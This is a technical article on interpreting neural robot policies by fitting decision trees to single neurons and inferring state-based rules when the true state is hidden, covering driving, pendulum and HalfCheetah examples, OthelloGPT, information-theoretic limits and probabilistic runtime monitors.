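# Extracting Logical Rules from Neural Robot Policies When the True State Is Hidden

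## States, observations and the problem of explaining a robot policy

A neural robot policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. People train these networks on data or by trial and error, and the networks often work well without containing anything a person could read as a reason for their actions. Rule extraction methods translate a trained network, or single neurons inside it, into short logical statements about the robot and its surroundings.

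One example is a car that must keep to its lane using only a front camera. Each image has 200 by 320 pixels in three colours, or 192,000 numbers, which the network turns into a steering command and a speed. The car's engineers care about the lateral deviation *d*, the distance between the car and the lane centre, and the heading error μ, the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. No instrument on the car measures either quantity, but an explanation the engineers could use might be that *d* is at least 0.1 m and μ is at least 0.1 rad, so the car is off to the right and recovering.

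Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, proposed a way to produce such explanations anyway, one neuron at a time. The full list of authors is Tsun-Hsuan Wang, Wei Xiao, Tim Seyde, Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus, all of MIT. At the 2023 Conference on Robot Learning the work had a new title and a somewhat different emphasis: Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, added a comparison with earlier findings on what makes rules easy for people to read, and moved their score for whether the inferred rules are true from the main text to an appendix. ("Disentangled" describes a network whose neurons each track one underlying factor of the task, not a blend of several.)

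### The decision process

The formal setting is a tuple {*O*, *S*, *A*, *P*ₐ, *h*}. *S* is the set of states, *O* the set of observations and *A* the set of actions. The transition function *P*ₐ : *S* × *A* × *S* → [0, 1] gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. It is Markovian, meaning that the present state and action fix these probabilities and earlier history adds nothing. The observation model *h* : *S* → *O* maps each state to what the sensors deliver. The policy is a function π : *O* → *A*. One turn of the loop is then

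$$o_t = h(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P_a(s_t, a_t, \cdot)$$

While the network computes π(*o*ₜ), each neuron *i* outputs a real number, its response *z*ₜⁱ. A rollout records the observation, state, action and neuron responses at every step.

The notation simplifies two things. Writing the policy as π : *O* → *A* leaves out memory, but five of the six kinds of network in the experiments are recurrent, so their actions also depend on earlier observations. Defining *h* as a function of the state alone means that the lane-keeping car's state has to include everything that changes the picture, even the weather and the shadow of a tree. The rules, however, use only a few variables that people chose beforehand, and Wang and colleagues concede that these may not be expressive enough to capture what a policy has learned.

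The observation model also maps only from states to observations. It may be impossible to recover *s*ₜ from *o*ₜ, since two different states may produce the same image.

### Predicates and decision trees

A predicate is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "*d* ≤ 0.04". The sign ∧ joins predicates into a conjunction, which is true when every part is true, and ∨ joins them into a disjunction, which is true when at least one part is true. These building blocks are also used outside robotics. For example, *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with the control of mobile-phone networks, builds IF–THEN rules from predicates such as "CQI < 5", where CQI is a measure of radio channel quality.

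A decision tree arranges such tests in an order. The first test, at the root, compares a variable with a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow to the next test, until a branch ends in a leaf. The leaf gives the tree's prediction, which can be a category or, in a regression tree, a number. The trees discussed here are regression trees whose leaves predict a neuron's response. The tests from the root to a leaf form the decision path, and their conjunction is the state-grounded rule.

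One neuron in a driving network of Wang and colleagues has a tree with four tests and five leaves. Besides *d* and μ it uses the speed *v*. Its five decision paths are:

- *d* ≤ −0.15 ∧ *v* ≤ 7.65
- *d* ≤ −0.15 ∧ *v* > 7.65
- −0.15 < *d* ≤ 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06
- *d* > 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06
- *d* > −0.15 ∧ μ > 0.06

Suppose the car is at *d* = 0.10 with μ = 0.02 and *v* = 7.5. The root test, *d* ≤ −0.15, fails. The next test, μ ≤ 0.06, succeeds, and then *d* ≤ 0.04 fails. So the car falls under the rule "*d* > 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06". The full path also includes *d* > −0.15, but the simplified rule drops it because *d* > 0.04 implies it. None of these tests involves the speed. If positive *d* means right of the centre, as the paper's illustrations suggest, the rule covers a car slightly or far to the right that has not turned much in the positive direction. The tree classifies states in the sense that every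 possible state follows exactly one of its five paths.

Each test in these trees uses a single variable, so each leaf describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. Steering by a weighted sum of *d* and μ is an ordinary way to follow a lane, but a tree would need a staircase of many small boxes to approximate it.

Researchers have long used decision trees to explain policies, usually whole ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tree policies whose internal nodes test features of the state and whose leaves store estimates of the future reward for each action. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distils a trained network into a tree and then prunes it, using the number of leaves as a proxy for how hard the tree is to read. Such a tree can replace the network, but it needs its input variables while the robot runs. For the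 camera car, those would be *d* and μ, which are unavailable.

The neuron-level method keeps the network in control of the robot and attaches a separate tree to each neuron. Some of the better evidence on whether single neurons behave like rules comes from a board game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fitted decision trees to neurons of a model that plays Othello. A substantial fraction of the neurons followed explicit logical conditions, and replacing these neurons with their trees preserved most of the model's accuracy. However, the trees captured the network only in part, and the discrete squares of an Othello board differ from the continuous distances on a road.

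### Where the words come from and where the inputs come from

For every neuron *i*, Wang and colleagues want a mapping

$$f_S^i : \mathbb{R} \to L$$

where *L* is a set of rules about the state. The subscript *S* marks the vocabulary: the rules mention *d*, μ and other state variables. The input is a single real number, the neuron's response. The state appears nowhere among the inputs, and the reason they give is that a deployed robot may have no access to it. To build the mapping they fit a tree from recorded states to responses and then train a response classifier that guesses the decision path from the response alone.

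On the road, an image enters the network, the neuron outputs a number, and the classifier picks one of the five paths above, such as "*d* > 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06". Because *d* has not been measured, the rule is an inference about where the car is, and it can be false even when the tree it comes from describes the neuron well.

Building the mapping requires recorded states, which a simulator can readily provide. VISTA, the driving simulator in these experiments, first updates the position and heading of a virtual car with a model of vehicle motion. It then finds the nearest frame in a library of real driving footage, projects that frame into three dimensions and re-renders it from the virtual car's viewpoint (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *VISTA 2.0*). Because VISTA computes the car's pose before it renders the image, anyone can log the two together. An instrumented test track can also provide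 states, since surveyed lane lines and a precise positioning unit yield *d* and μ without the camera. A car on an ordinary road has no surveyed lane lines and usually lacks the expensive positioning unit as well.

### Six networks and three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of small network, with similar numbers of cells in each. The fully connected network (FC) has no memory and passes each input straight through its layers. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) carries a memory from step to step, with learned gates that control how much of it to overwrite. Long short-term memory (LSTM) adds a separate cell state that can hold information for longer. The ODE-RNN lets its memory evolve under a learned differential equation between observations. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces such an equation with an explicit formula. The neural circuit policy (NCP) is sparsely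 wired in four layers, from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons, and its units follow the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I, t)\right] \odot x + f(x, I, t) \odot A$$

Here *x* is the vector of unit values, *I* the input, τ a set of fixed time constants, *A* a bias vector and *f* a learned function; ⊙ multiplies element by element. Because *f* appears inside the bracket, the input changes both how quickly each unit's value decays and the level it moves towards.

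The trees describe one layer per network: the last layer before the output in the FC, the command neurons in the NCP, and the recurrent state in the rest. Hasani and Rus are also among the inventors of the NCP, which scores best on most of the paper's interpretability measures.

The three tasks are progressively harder. In Pendulum, a motor of limited strength has to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a plane earns reward for moving forward. In the driving task, a car in VISTA uses camera images to follow its lane.

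| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 3 numbers | 17 numbers | 200 × 320 colour image |
| State variables available to the rules | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Action | 1 torque | 6 torques | steering and speed |
| Neurons described per network | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Rollouts behind the trees | 100, up to 100 steps each | 100, up to 1,000 steps each | 100, up to 100 steps each |

Of the tasks in these columns, only driving has a hidden state. According to Gymnasium's *Pendulum* documentation, the observation consists of cos θ, sin θ and the angular velocity, where θ is the rod's angle. Since θ can be recovered from its sine and cosine, the observation determines both variables in the rules. HalfCheetah's state is nearly as visible. Gym's *Half Cheetah* page describes the 17 observed numbers as positions of body parts followed by their velocities, and the rules use eight positions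 and nine velocities. The rules leave out how far the cheetah has run, a coordinate that users can also omit from the observation, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* page. For both tasks, an engineer could skip the classifier and give the tree these variables directly. Driving is therefore the only task with the problem that motivates the method. Its six variables are speed, heading, deviation along the lane, road curvature, *d* and μ.

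The driving policies also learned differently from the others. For Pendulum and HalfCheetah, Wang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard trial-and-error algorithm. For driving, they started with about two hours of real footage and used a privileged controller, which has access to the simulator's true state, to compute the correct command for each synthesized view. The network learned to reproduce those commands from about 200,000 images. Because the commands were computed from the true state, the network's neurons may be easier to describe in state variables than those of a policy trained on human driving. Amini and colleagues ran VISTA-trained policies on a full-size car without modification, but the rules of Wang and colleagues describe driving inside the simulator.

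### What a policy does and what it ought to do

A rule produced by this process is an extracted specification, which describes how the network behaves. People write requirements to state how it ought to behave, such as "the car never strays more than half a metre from the lane centre". Because both can use the same variables and logical symbols, readers can easily mistake a tidy extracted rule for evidence that the policy is sound.

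The driving experiments provide a counterexample, in which the method described a network that failed to learn the task about as well as one that succeeded. The failed network, an ODE-RNN, covered only 42% of the path length without a crash, while the other five networks covered between 92% and 100%. On the paper's score for how well inferred rules agree with the true state, where 1 is perfect, the ODE-RNN reached 0.55 and the fully connected network, which did not crash, reached 0.54.

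Engineers therefore need both kinds of statement to check a policy, whether they compare the two in advance or monitor the robot for violations as it runs. When an extracted rule conflicts with a requirement, either the policy or the extraction may be wrong. With agreement scores near 0.55, engineers would have to rule out an extraction error before blaming the policy.

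## Fitting decision trees from states to neuron responses

The response classifier can only choose among the paths of a neuron's tree, so it cannot correct a tree that describes the neuron badly despite being fit to the true states.

### From rollouts to rules

Wang and colleagues first log rollouts of the finished policy. They choose a layer with few enough neurons that a person could read a tree for every one of them. For neuron *i*, the fit uses only the pairs of state and response:

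$$\min_{\theta^i}\; \sum_t \big(z_t^i - T_{\theta^i}(s_t)\big)^2 \tag{1}$$

The sum runs over every time step in the log. *T* is the tree, θⁱ stands for its tests and leaf values, and *ẑ*ₜⁱ is its prediction for the state *s*ₜ. Because the fit minimizes squared errors, the best value for a leaf is the mean response over the time steps that reach it.

The fitting algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which grows a tree one split at a time. It tries every variable and every threshold, and each candidate divides the time steps into a left group of size *n*_L and a right group of size *n*_R. Wang and colleagues rank the candidates by Friedman's improvement score, which for squared error is

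$$\frac{n_L\, n_R}{n_L + n_R}\left(\bar z_L - \bar z_R\right)^2$$

where the barred symbols are the two groups' mean responses. A split scores well when both groups are large and their means lie far apart. CART keeps the best one and repeats the search inside each group. It never goes back to reconsider an earlier split, so the tree it returns need not be the true minimum of equation 1.

Each route from root to leaf then becomes a conjunction:

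$$\bigwedge_{n \in \mathcal{P}^i_{(s_t)},\; j = g(n)} \left(s_t^j \le c_n\right) \;\longleftrightarrow\; \text{behaviour extracted from } \hat z_t^i \text{ via } T_{\theta^i} \tag{2}$$

Here 𝒫 is the decision path that the state *s*ₜ follows, *n* runs over the tests on that path, *g*(*n*) gives the variable that test *n* uses, and *c*ₙ is that test's threshold. The formula shows only ≤ inequalities, as if every test succeeded. A failed test adds the opposite one, so the rules in the paper contain both kinds of inequality.

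The conjunction gives only the conditions under which the neuron outputs roughly *ẑ*. The leaf shows whether that value is high or low. People add names like "recover" or "stabilize" after looking at the conditions and the robot.

### What the settings do to the rules

Wang and colleagues limit every tree to a depth of 3, so a rule has at most three tests and a tree has at most eight leaves.

They also require each leaf to hold at least 10% of the recorded time steps. With a full log, a single rule must therefore cover at least 1,000 steps on Pendulum and 10,000 on HalfCheetah. This prevents the tree from forming rules based on a few unusual time steps, but it can also hide rare events that matter. If a robot stumbles in 2% of its time steps, the stumbles cannot have their own leaf, and the tree averages them with more common behavior.

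Cost-complexity pruning then removes splits that contribute too little. It looks for the subtree that minimizes

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|$$

where *R*(*T*) is the tree's mean squared error and |*T*| its number of leaves. As the documentation of scikit-learn, the Python library behind these trees, explains, a larger α prunes more nodes. The value is 0.003 for Pendulum and driving and 0.001 for HalfCheetah. Since the squared error is in the response's own units, α is an absolute bar. Suppose the responses enter the fit unscaled and a neuron's responses have a standard deviation below about 0.055. Their variance is then below 0.003, and no split can survive, even if the neuron follows the state perfectly.

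Shorter rules group together more varied neuron responses, as Wang and colleagues show by refitting the Pendulum trees with other settings. They measure how much a neuron's response varies among time steps on the same path, on a scale where its full range is 1. For the NCP, this variance is 0.0186 with a leaf minimum of 1%, 0.0240 with the usual 10% and 0.0285 with 20%. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases it from 0.0207 to 0.0305. A variance of 0.0240 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15% of the neuron's range, so time steps that share a rule can still have quite different responses.

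The data also depend on the policy, because it controls the robot during the 100 recorded rollouts. A policy that balances the rod early will spend the rest of the rollout near the upright position, and the 10% minimum makes the tree more likely to distinguish between states there than between states during the swing. The outermost boxes have no outer edge, so they include states that never occurred in any rollout, where the rule is extrapolation. Neighbouring steps of a rollout resemble each other, so 10,000 steps are much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent samples.

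### A pendulum neuron, worked through

Command neuron 3 of the NCP on Pendulum has one of the clearest trees in the paper. The angle θ is 0 when the rod stands upright and runs from −π to π, and positive angular velocity θ̇ means clockwise motion. The five paths that Wang and colleagues list simplify to:

- θ̇ ≤ −0.33
- −0.33 < θ̇ ≤ 0.44
- θ̇ > 0.44 ∧ θ ≤ −1.31
- θ̇ > 0.44 ∧ −1.31 < θ ≤ 1.44
- θ̇ > 0.44 ∧ θ > 1.44

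In the state θ = 0.5, θ̇ = 1.0, the rod leans about 29° to the right and is falling further. This state fails the root test, θ̇ ≤ 0.44, and the next test on that branch, θ ≤ −1.31, but passes the third, θ ≤ 1.44. It therefore belongs to the rule "θ̇ > 0.44 ∧ −1.31 < θ ≤ 1.44", which covers a rod moving clockwise between about 75° left of upright and about 83° right of it.

So the neuron's response depends first on how the rod is turning, and position matters only when the rod turns clockwise. For clockwise motion, the tree separates a rod climbing on the left, one passing over the top and one dropping on the right. Anticlockwise motion faster than 0.33 falls into a single leaf, wherever the rod is.

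Neuron 3's rule for the top of the circle covers both a rod that has passed the top and is falling and one that is still rising towards its balance point, at θ = −0.5 with θ̇ = 1.0. A controller has to treat these two states differently, so neuron 3 alone cannot explain the torque. Command neuron 1 distinguishes them, since the thresholds in its tree at θ = −0.07 and θ = 0.27 put them in different leaves. Wang and colleagues observe that the neurons roughly divide the state space into quadrants and that each specializes in its own part.

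They describe neuron 3 as having strategies for swinging clockwise in the lower left and lower right and for "stabilizing positive angular velocity around the upright position". The tree shows the clockwise swinging but not the stabilizing, because it predicts the neuron's response and contains no torques.

### A neuron that follows a gait

HalfCheetah has too many state variables to draw as a map, so Wang and colleagues plot the responses of individual neurons over the robot's stride. In the NCP, the response of command neuron 7 rises and falls with the gait. Its six-leaf decision tree first splits on the angle of the back thigh at −0.27. Below that threshold, the tree splits on the same angle again at −0.5. Above −0.27, it splits on the angular velocity of the front shin at −8.45, then on the vertical speed of the body's front tip (at 0.18) in one branch and the angle of the back foot (at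 0.22) in the other.

In their interpretation, the thigh angle and shin velocity roughly separate stance, when a foot is on the ground, from flight, and the outermost branches handle the finer timing of lift-off and touchdown.

The list of rules in the paper's appendix does not quite match this tree. Where the figure has the extra thigh split at −0.5, the list has the word "conflict", which Wang and colleagues use for predicates that contradict each other. A leaf that holds at least a tenth of the data cannot have a contradictory path, because thousands of recorded states satisfied it. The mistake must have occurred when the rule was simplified or printed, and the missing path is presumably −0.5 < θ_T,B ≤ −0.27, where θ_T,B is the back thigh's angle. The same label appears in the lists for many other neurons, so the trees are a more reliable source for the rules than the lists.

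The tree is better evidence that neuron 7 follows the gait than that it follows the back thigh in particular. When the cheetah runs steadily, every joint goes through the same cycle, so a neuron that repeats with the stride will correlate with most of the 17 variables. CART keeps the variable with the best score even if another is only slightly worse. scikit-learn's guide *Decision Trees* also warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

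### Where the fit breaks down

Some neurons have no tree. In the driving task, this happened to one neuron each in the GRU, the LSTM and the NCP, and the list of rules has "None" for them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient correlation with any of the state variables. The NCP neuron seems to have been idle, because removing it left the driving score at 1.00. In general, though, a neuron with an empty tree may not be idle. It could respond to something outside the list of variables, or its output could vary too little to meet the pruning threshold.

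Memory causes a less visible failure. In a recurrent network, one state can come with many different responses. The variance of the response splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid s]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(z \mid s)\big]$$

A tree that takes only the current state as input can capture at most the first term, and making the tree deeper does not remove the second.

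The NCP's equation shows how this happens. While the learned function *f* is constant, a unit moves towards the level *fA*/(1/τ + *f*) at the rate 1/τ + *f*. Suppose τ is one second, *A* is 1, and *f* jumps from 0 to 1 when the car reaches a new state and stays there. The unit's value then follows 0.5(1 − e^(−2*t*)). It is 0.09 after a tenth of a second, which is about one camera frame in the driving task, and 0.43 after a full second. The state is the same at both moments, so the tree has to give the same prediction for both.

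A tree's thresholds may not mark real boundaries in a neuron's response, because a tree's predictions are piecewise constant, according to the scikit-learn documentation, while the units in these networks respond smoothly to their inputs. If a response rises linearly with the lateral deviation *d*, and *d* is spread evenly over the rollouts, CART splits the range into halves and then quarters, and those four leaves already account for 15/16 of the variance. This is an excellent fit by the usual standards, but the neuron's response doesn't fall into four categories, and the thresholds would move if the rollouts included more driving on the right. Command neuron 4 in the driving NCP may be a real example. Its tree uses only speed, with thresholds at 7.45, 7.78 and 8.08, and the 7.78 threshold may have no special meaning.

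The variables people choose for a tree can also create boundaries that are absent from the network's inputs. A pendulum hanging straight down has an angle of both π and −π, so when it swings clockwise through the bottom, its state jumps from the leaf "θ̇ > 0.44 ∧ θ > 1.44" to the leaf "θ̇ > 0.44 ∧ θ ≤ −1.31", although the pendulum has hardly moved. The network receives the sine and cosine of the angle, which change smoothly there. Trees fitted to sine and cosine would avoid this jump, but their rules would be harder to read.

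In the fully connected driving network, one neuron has a leaf whose only condition is *v* ≤ 7.30, and several others also have rules about speed. This network has no memory, and a single still image contains little direct evidence of how fast a car is going. Speed probably correlates with something visible, since the policy set the speed a moment earlier from nearly the same view. If so, the rule accurately describes the rollouts but not what the neuron responds to, because Equation 1 rewards any variable that predicts the response, whatever the reason.

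### The same technique on a transformer

To learn what neurons do, rather than only what they correlate with, researchers have to change the neurons and see what happens to the output. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* does this for a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of legal Othello moves. It encodes the board state as 320 yes-or-no features. For each of the 64 squares, these record whether the square is "mine", "theirs" or empty, whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped the square's piece.

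The settings are much more permissive than those for the robots. The trees have depth 4, and a leaf needs only 50 positions. The 6,000 training games, at up to 60 moves each, supply up to 360,000 positions, so a leaf can hold as little as 0.014% of the data, compared with 10% for the robots. A tree can therefore produce a rule for a neuron that responds to one rare diagonal.

In layer 5, the trees reached an *R*² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. *R*² is the share of the response's variance that the tree accounts for, so a neuron above that threshold may still have nearly 30% of its variance unexplained. A sparse linear regression did worse than the trees on the same features. RIPPER, an older rule-learning algorithm, also did worse on these features when the task was only to predict whether a neuron was on or off.

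Unlike Wang and colleagues, who turn every leaf of a tree into a rule, the researchers keep only the paths that lead to high responses. They join these paths with ∨ to form one statement per neuron about when it is active. Anyone can then enter a board pattern and get back the neurons whose statements it satisfies.

For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They used this lookup to find the neurons for one pattern and set their outputs to zero. If the rules are right, this should make the network worse at predicting the move when that pattern makes it legal and have little effect when the other pattern does.

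Over 500 test games, the probability of the move fell by an average of 0.057 in the targeted positions and 0.031 in the control positions. It dropped below a tenth of its original value in 29% of targeted cases and 9% of controls. The contrast was sharper away from the centre of the board, where the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of targeted cases and 0.76% of controls. The trees had evidently identified neurons with a specific function. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about 70% of targeted cases, so other parts of the network must contribute to the same prediction.

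Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tested and rejected a theory of how OthelloGPT computes which pieces flip. Maar considers this mild evidence against reading single neurons as rules at all, but notes that the test covered only a very specific set of rules. The tree study is also limited, because a depth-4 tree may miss a rule with five conditions, and a tree for one neuron cannot show a computation that several neurons share.

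The Othello researchers also fitted trees that took the outputs of linear probes as input instead of the true board. Linear probes are simple classifiers, used here to predict the status of a square from the network's internal activations. These trees performed about as well as those fitted using the true board. OthelloGPT is a favourable case for this method, because a probe trained after layer 5 identified the status of squares with 99.4% accuracy.

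## What observations can reveal about the state

OthelloGPT's input is a list of moves, which determines the whole board and therefore whether any rule about the board is true. A camera image determines much less about the state of a road, and the missing information limits every method that infers state-grounded rules, however good its classifier.

Let *C*(*o*₀, …, *o*ₜ) be the set of states that the robot could be in after a series of observations. An observer can recover a rule φ exactly if and only if φ has the same truth value in every one of those states:

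$$\varphi(s) = \varphi(s') \quad \text{for all } s, s' \in C(o_0, \dots, o_t)$$

A procedure that uses only the observations can determine φ exactly when φ has the same value in every state compatible with them. If φ is true in one compatible state and false in another, the procedure must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

An observation can establish that a rule holds without determining the exact state. If a car's deviation *d* could be anything from 0.10 to 0.30 m and its heading error μ is certainly below 0.06, the rule "*d* > 0.04 ∧ μ ≤ 0.06" is true throughout that range. Uncertainty about the state matters only when the states compatible with the observation lie on both sides of a threshold.

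### A pendulum seen through a camera

Suppose the pendulum policy received camera images instead of its three numbers. A still image shows the rod's angle but not its velocity, so a rising rod and a falling rod can look identical. When different states produce the same observation, this is called aliasing.

The tree for command neuron 3 of the NCP has five rules about the angle θ and the angular velocity θ̇. An image that shows θ = 1.00 excludes the two rules that require θ ≤ −1.31 or θ > 1.44. The other three differ only in velocity, with boundaries at −0.33 and 0.44, so the image doesn't determine which one applies.

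A second image can. If the angle is 1.00 in one image and 0.97 in another taken 0.05 s later, then

$$\dot\theta \approx \frac{0.97 - 1.00}{0.05} = -0.6$$

and only the rule "θ̇ ≤ −0.33" fits. But if each angle may be off by 0.01, the change in angle lies between −0.05 and −0.01, and the velocity between −1.0 and −0.2. That range includes −0.33, so the rule is undecided again. Dividing by such a short interval turns a small error in the angles into a large error in the velocity.

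Images taken further apart would reduce this error. Over 0.1 s the same angle errors contribute only ±0.2, so a steady velocity estimated at −0.6 would lie between −0.8 and −0.4, and the rule would be true. But a leaning rod accelerates. With no motor torque, a uniform rod one metre long that leans 1 rad from upright accelerates at about 12 rad/s², so its velocity changes by about 0.6 in 0.05 s. The quotient above is roughly the rod's velocity halfway between the two images. By the second image the velocity would be about −0.3, which makes the rule false even if both angles are measured perfectly. An observer therefore needs a model of the rod's motion to infer its present state from a history of images.

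Some aliasing remains even with the full observation history. For example, a stationary car keeps receiving the same image, so waiting won't distinguish two positions that look alike.

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) shows how to compute the set of states compatible with the observations so far, for a system with finitely many states. The calculation starts with every initial state that could have produced the first observation. After each new observation, it collects all the states the system could have moved to and drops those that could not have produced that observation.

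In one example, a plane approaches a runway through zones D₂, D₁ and D₀ while a noisy sensor reports whether a ground vehicle is at position R, M or L. After the reports R, M and L, four states are still possible. One of them is very risky, with the vehicle at M and the plane in D₀. It is possible even though the last report was L, because the sensor makes mistakes. *Runtime Verification for Timed Event Streams with Partial Information* applies the same idea to event logs with gaps, using an abstract stream to represent every trace that could have occurred in a gap.

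### How much information reaches the inferred rule

Exact recovery either succeeds or fails, but information theory can also measure partial knowledge. The entropy *H*(*r*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which rule *r* is in force. For five equally likely rules, it is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The mutual information *I*(*r*; *y*) = *H*(*r*) − *H*(*r* | *y*) is the average amount by which knowing *y* reduces that uncertainty.

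In a policy without memory, the state *s* produces an observation *o*, the observation produces a neuron response *z*, and the response classifier turns *z* into an inferred rule *r̂*. Each step uses only the result of the previous one. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$s \to o \to z \to \hat r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(s; \hat r) \le I(s; z) \le I(s; o)$$

This holds because *z* adds nothing about *s* once *o* is known, so *I*(*s*; *o*, *z*) = *I*(*s*; *o*). The same quantity also equals *I*(*s*; *z*) + *I*(*s*; *o* | *z*), and the second term cannot be negative. The true rule *r* is a function of the state, so the inequalities also hold with *r* in place of *s*. A better classifier can use more of the information in the response, but it cannot recover information that the camera or the network has lost.

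Wang and colleagues' classifier loses more information about the state than the camera does, because it uses only one neuron. An image may show clearly which side of the lane centre the car is on, while the neuron outputs nearly the same number for both sides. Using several neurons together could recover some of this information.

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. If there are *K* possible rules and the classifier is wrong with probability *e*, then

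$$H(r \mid z) \le h(e) + e \log_2 (K-1), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Suppose a neuron's tree has five equally common rules and the response carries 1 bit about which one is in force. That leaves 1.32 bits of uncertainty. The smallest *e* that satisfies the inequality is then about 0.25, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong in at least about a quarter of the time steps. For the still image of the pendulum, three equally likely rules remain, so the uncertainty is 1.58 bits and the bound is 2/3, the same error rate as guessing at random among the three.

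These are averages over the states the robot visits. It can be easy to tell whether a rule applies from most images but impossible from a few, and those few may be the ones that matter for safety.

Wang and colleagues score the inferred rules by their decision path accuracy, the average share of a rule's conditions that hold in the true state. This score reflects the combined losses in the camera, the neuron and the classifier. Wang and colleagues leave to future work an estimate of how much information the observations carry about the chosen symbols. Training a large separate network to predict the rule directly from images could give a partial answer. If it were right 95% of the time on new images, the images would permit at least that accuracy, and the extra errors of a much worse response classifier would have to come from the neuron or the classifier. A failure would be harder to interpret,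 since the separate network might be too weak.

### What memory changes

In a recurrent policy, the response depends on every observation so far, so the chain becomes

$$(s_0,\dots,s_t) \to (o_0,\dots,o_t) \to z_t \to \hat r_t$$

The upper limit is now *I*(*r*ₜ; *o*₀, …, *o*ₜ), which depends on the whole history of observations, so the response can carry more information about the present state than the present image does. For example, a recurrent unit that combines the last two pendulum angles can distinguish a rising rod from a falling one, so the minimum error of 2/3 for a still image does not apply to it.

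In the driving task, the recurrent networks can likewise estimate speed from the change between frames. They may not, because training a network to steer does not reward it for storing quantities that don't affect steering.

Memory can also make a single response harder to interpret. Continuous-time units settle slowly, so a car that has just entered one state can produce the same response as a car that has been in a different state for some time. A classifier would need several successive responses to tell these cases apart.

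### Inferring the rule from the network's responses

Wang and colleagues' method needs no model of how the robot moves when it is used at run time. It also bases its explanation on how the network's neurons respond. If the car is on the left of the lane but a neuron responds as it usually does when the car is on the right, the inferred rule is false, but it may help an engineer understand why the car steered the wrong way.

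The main drawback is that the mapping always returns a rule. With the two blurred pendulum angles, it would pick one side of the −0.33 threshold without showing that the observations are consistent with both. Engineers could add a confidence score, but they would calibrate it on the recorded rollouts, so it might be misleading on a road that looks different.

### Estimating the state first

Another approach is to estimate the state from the observations and then evaluate each predicate on the estimate. If the estimate is a set of states, a predicate is "true" when it holds for all of them, "false" when it holds for none and "unknown" otherwise. On the pendulum, where the estimate of θ̇ ranges from −1.0 to −0.2, "θ̇ ≤ 0.44" is true because it holds over the whole range, and "θ̇ ≤ −0.33" is unknown because it holds over only part of it.

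A set treats a remote possibility like a likely one. A belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each state, can distinguish them. After each observation the belief becomes

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\Pr(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{\hat s} \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid \hat s) \sum_s P(\hat s \mid s)\, b_t(s)}$$

Junges and colleagues work this out for the landing plane. The plane starts at R and is equally likely to stay there or move to M. The sensor reports M with probability 1/3 if the plane is at R and 3/4 if it is at M. After a report of M, the weights are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 for R and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 for M. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 4/13 and 9/13. After a further report of L, the belief puts more than 0.99 on the plane being at L and only 0.0001 on the very risky state. The set of compatible states was not enough to determine whether the plane was in that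 risky state. The belief makes this very unlikely, but only because the model now includes probabilities for how the plane moves.

The probability of a predicate is the total belief in the states where it is true. For the pendulum, suppose each angle error is equally likely to be anywhere within ±0.01, the two errors are independent, and all velocities were equally plausible beforehand. Then "θ̇ ≤ −0.33" has a probability of 0.947.

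To turn such a probability back into a truth value, someone has to choose a tolerance. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, define a predicate as satisfied when

$$P\big(\lambda_{\alpha}(x) < 0\big) > 1 - \varepsilon$$

where *x* is the robot's state, α stands for uncertain quantities such as the position of an obstacle, λ is a function of both, and ε is the tolerance. They define negation by flipping the sign of λ, so a formula and its negation can both be satisfied or both be violated. With a small ε, both fail whenever the evidence is too weak for either, which amounts to a third value, "unknown".

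The pendulum rule shows that the result can depend on small changes in ε or in the assumed sensor errors. At ε = 0.05, the rule's probability of 0.947 is just below the required 0.95, so the rule is unknown. At ε = 0.1, it is true. If the angle errors follow a bell curve instead of a flat distribution with the same spread, the probability rises to 0.951 and the rule is true even at ε = 0.05. Few engineers know the shape of their sensors' error distribution well enough to rely on that difference.

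A belief can also be wrong. Sadigh and Kapoor simulate a quadrotor that has to fly below a ceiling without knowing exactly where the ceiling is. A classifier estimates the safe region from sensor readings, and the controller must keep the quadrotor inside that region with probability above 0.95. The first estimate puts the ceiling too high, and the quadrotor would crash if it never updated that estimate. The 0.95 is a probability under the model, so the real probability of staying safe could be lower if the model fits poorly.

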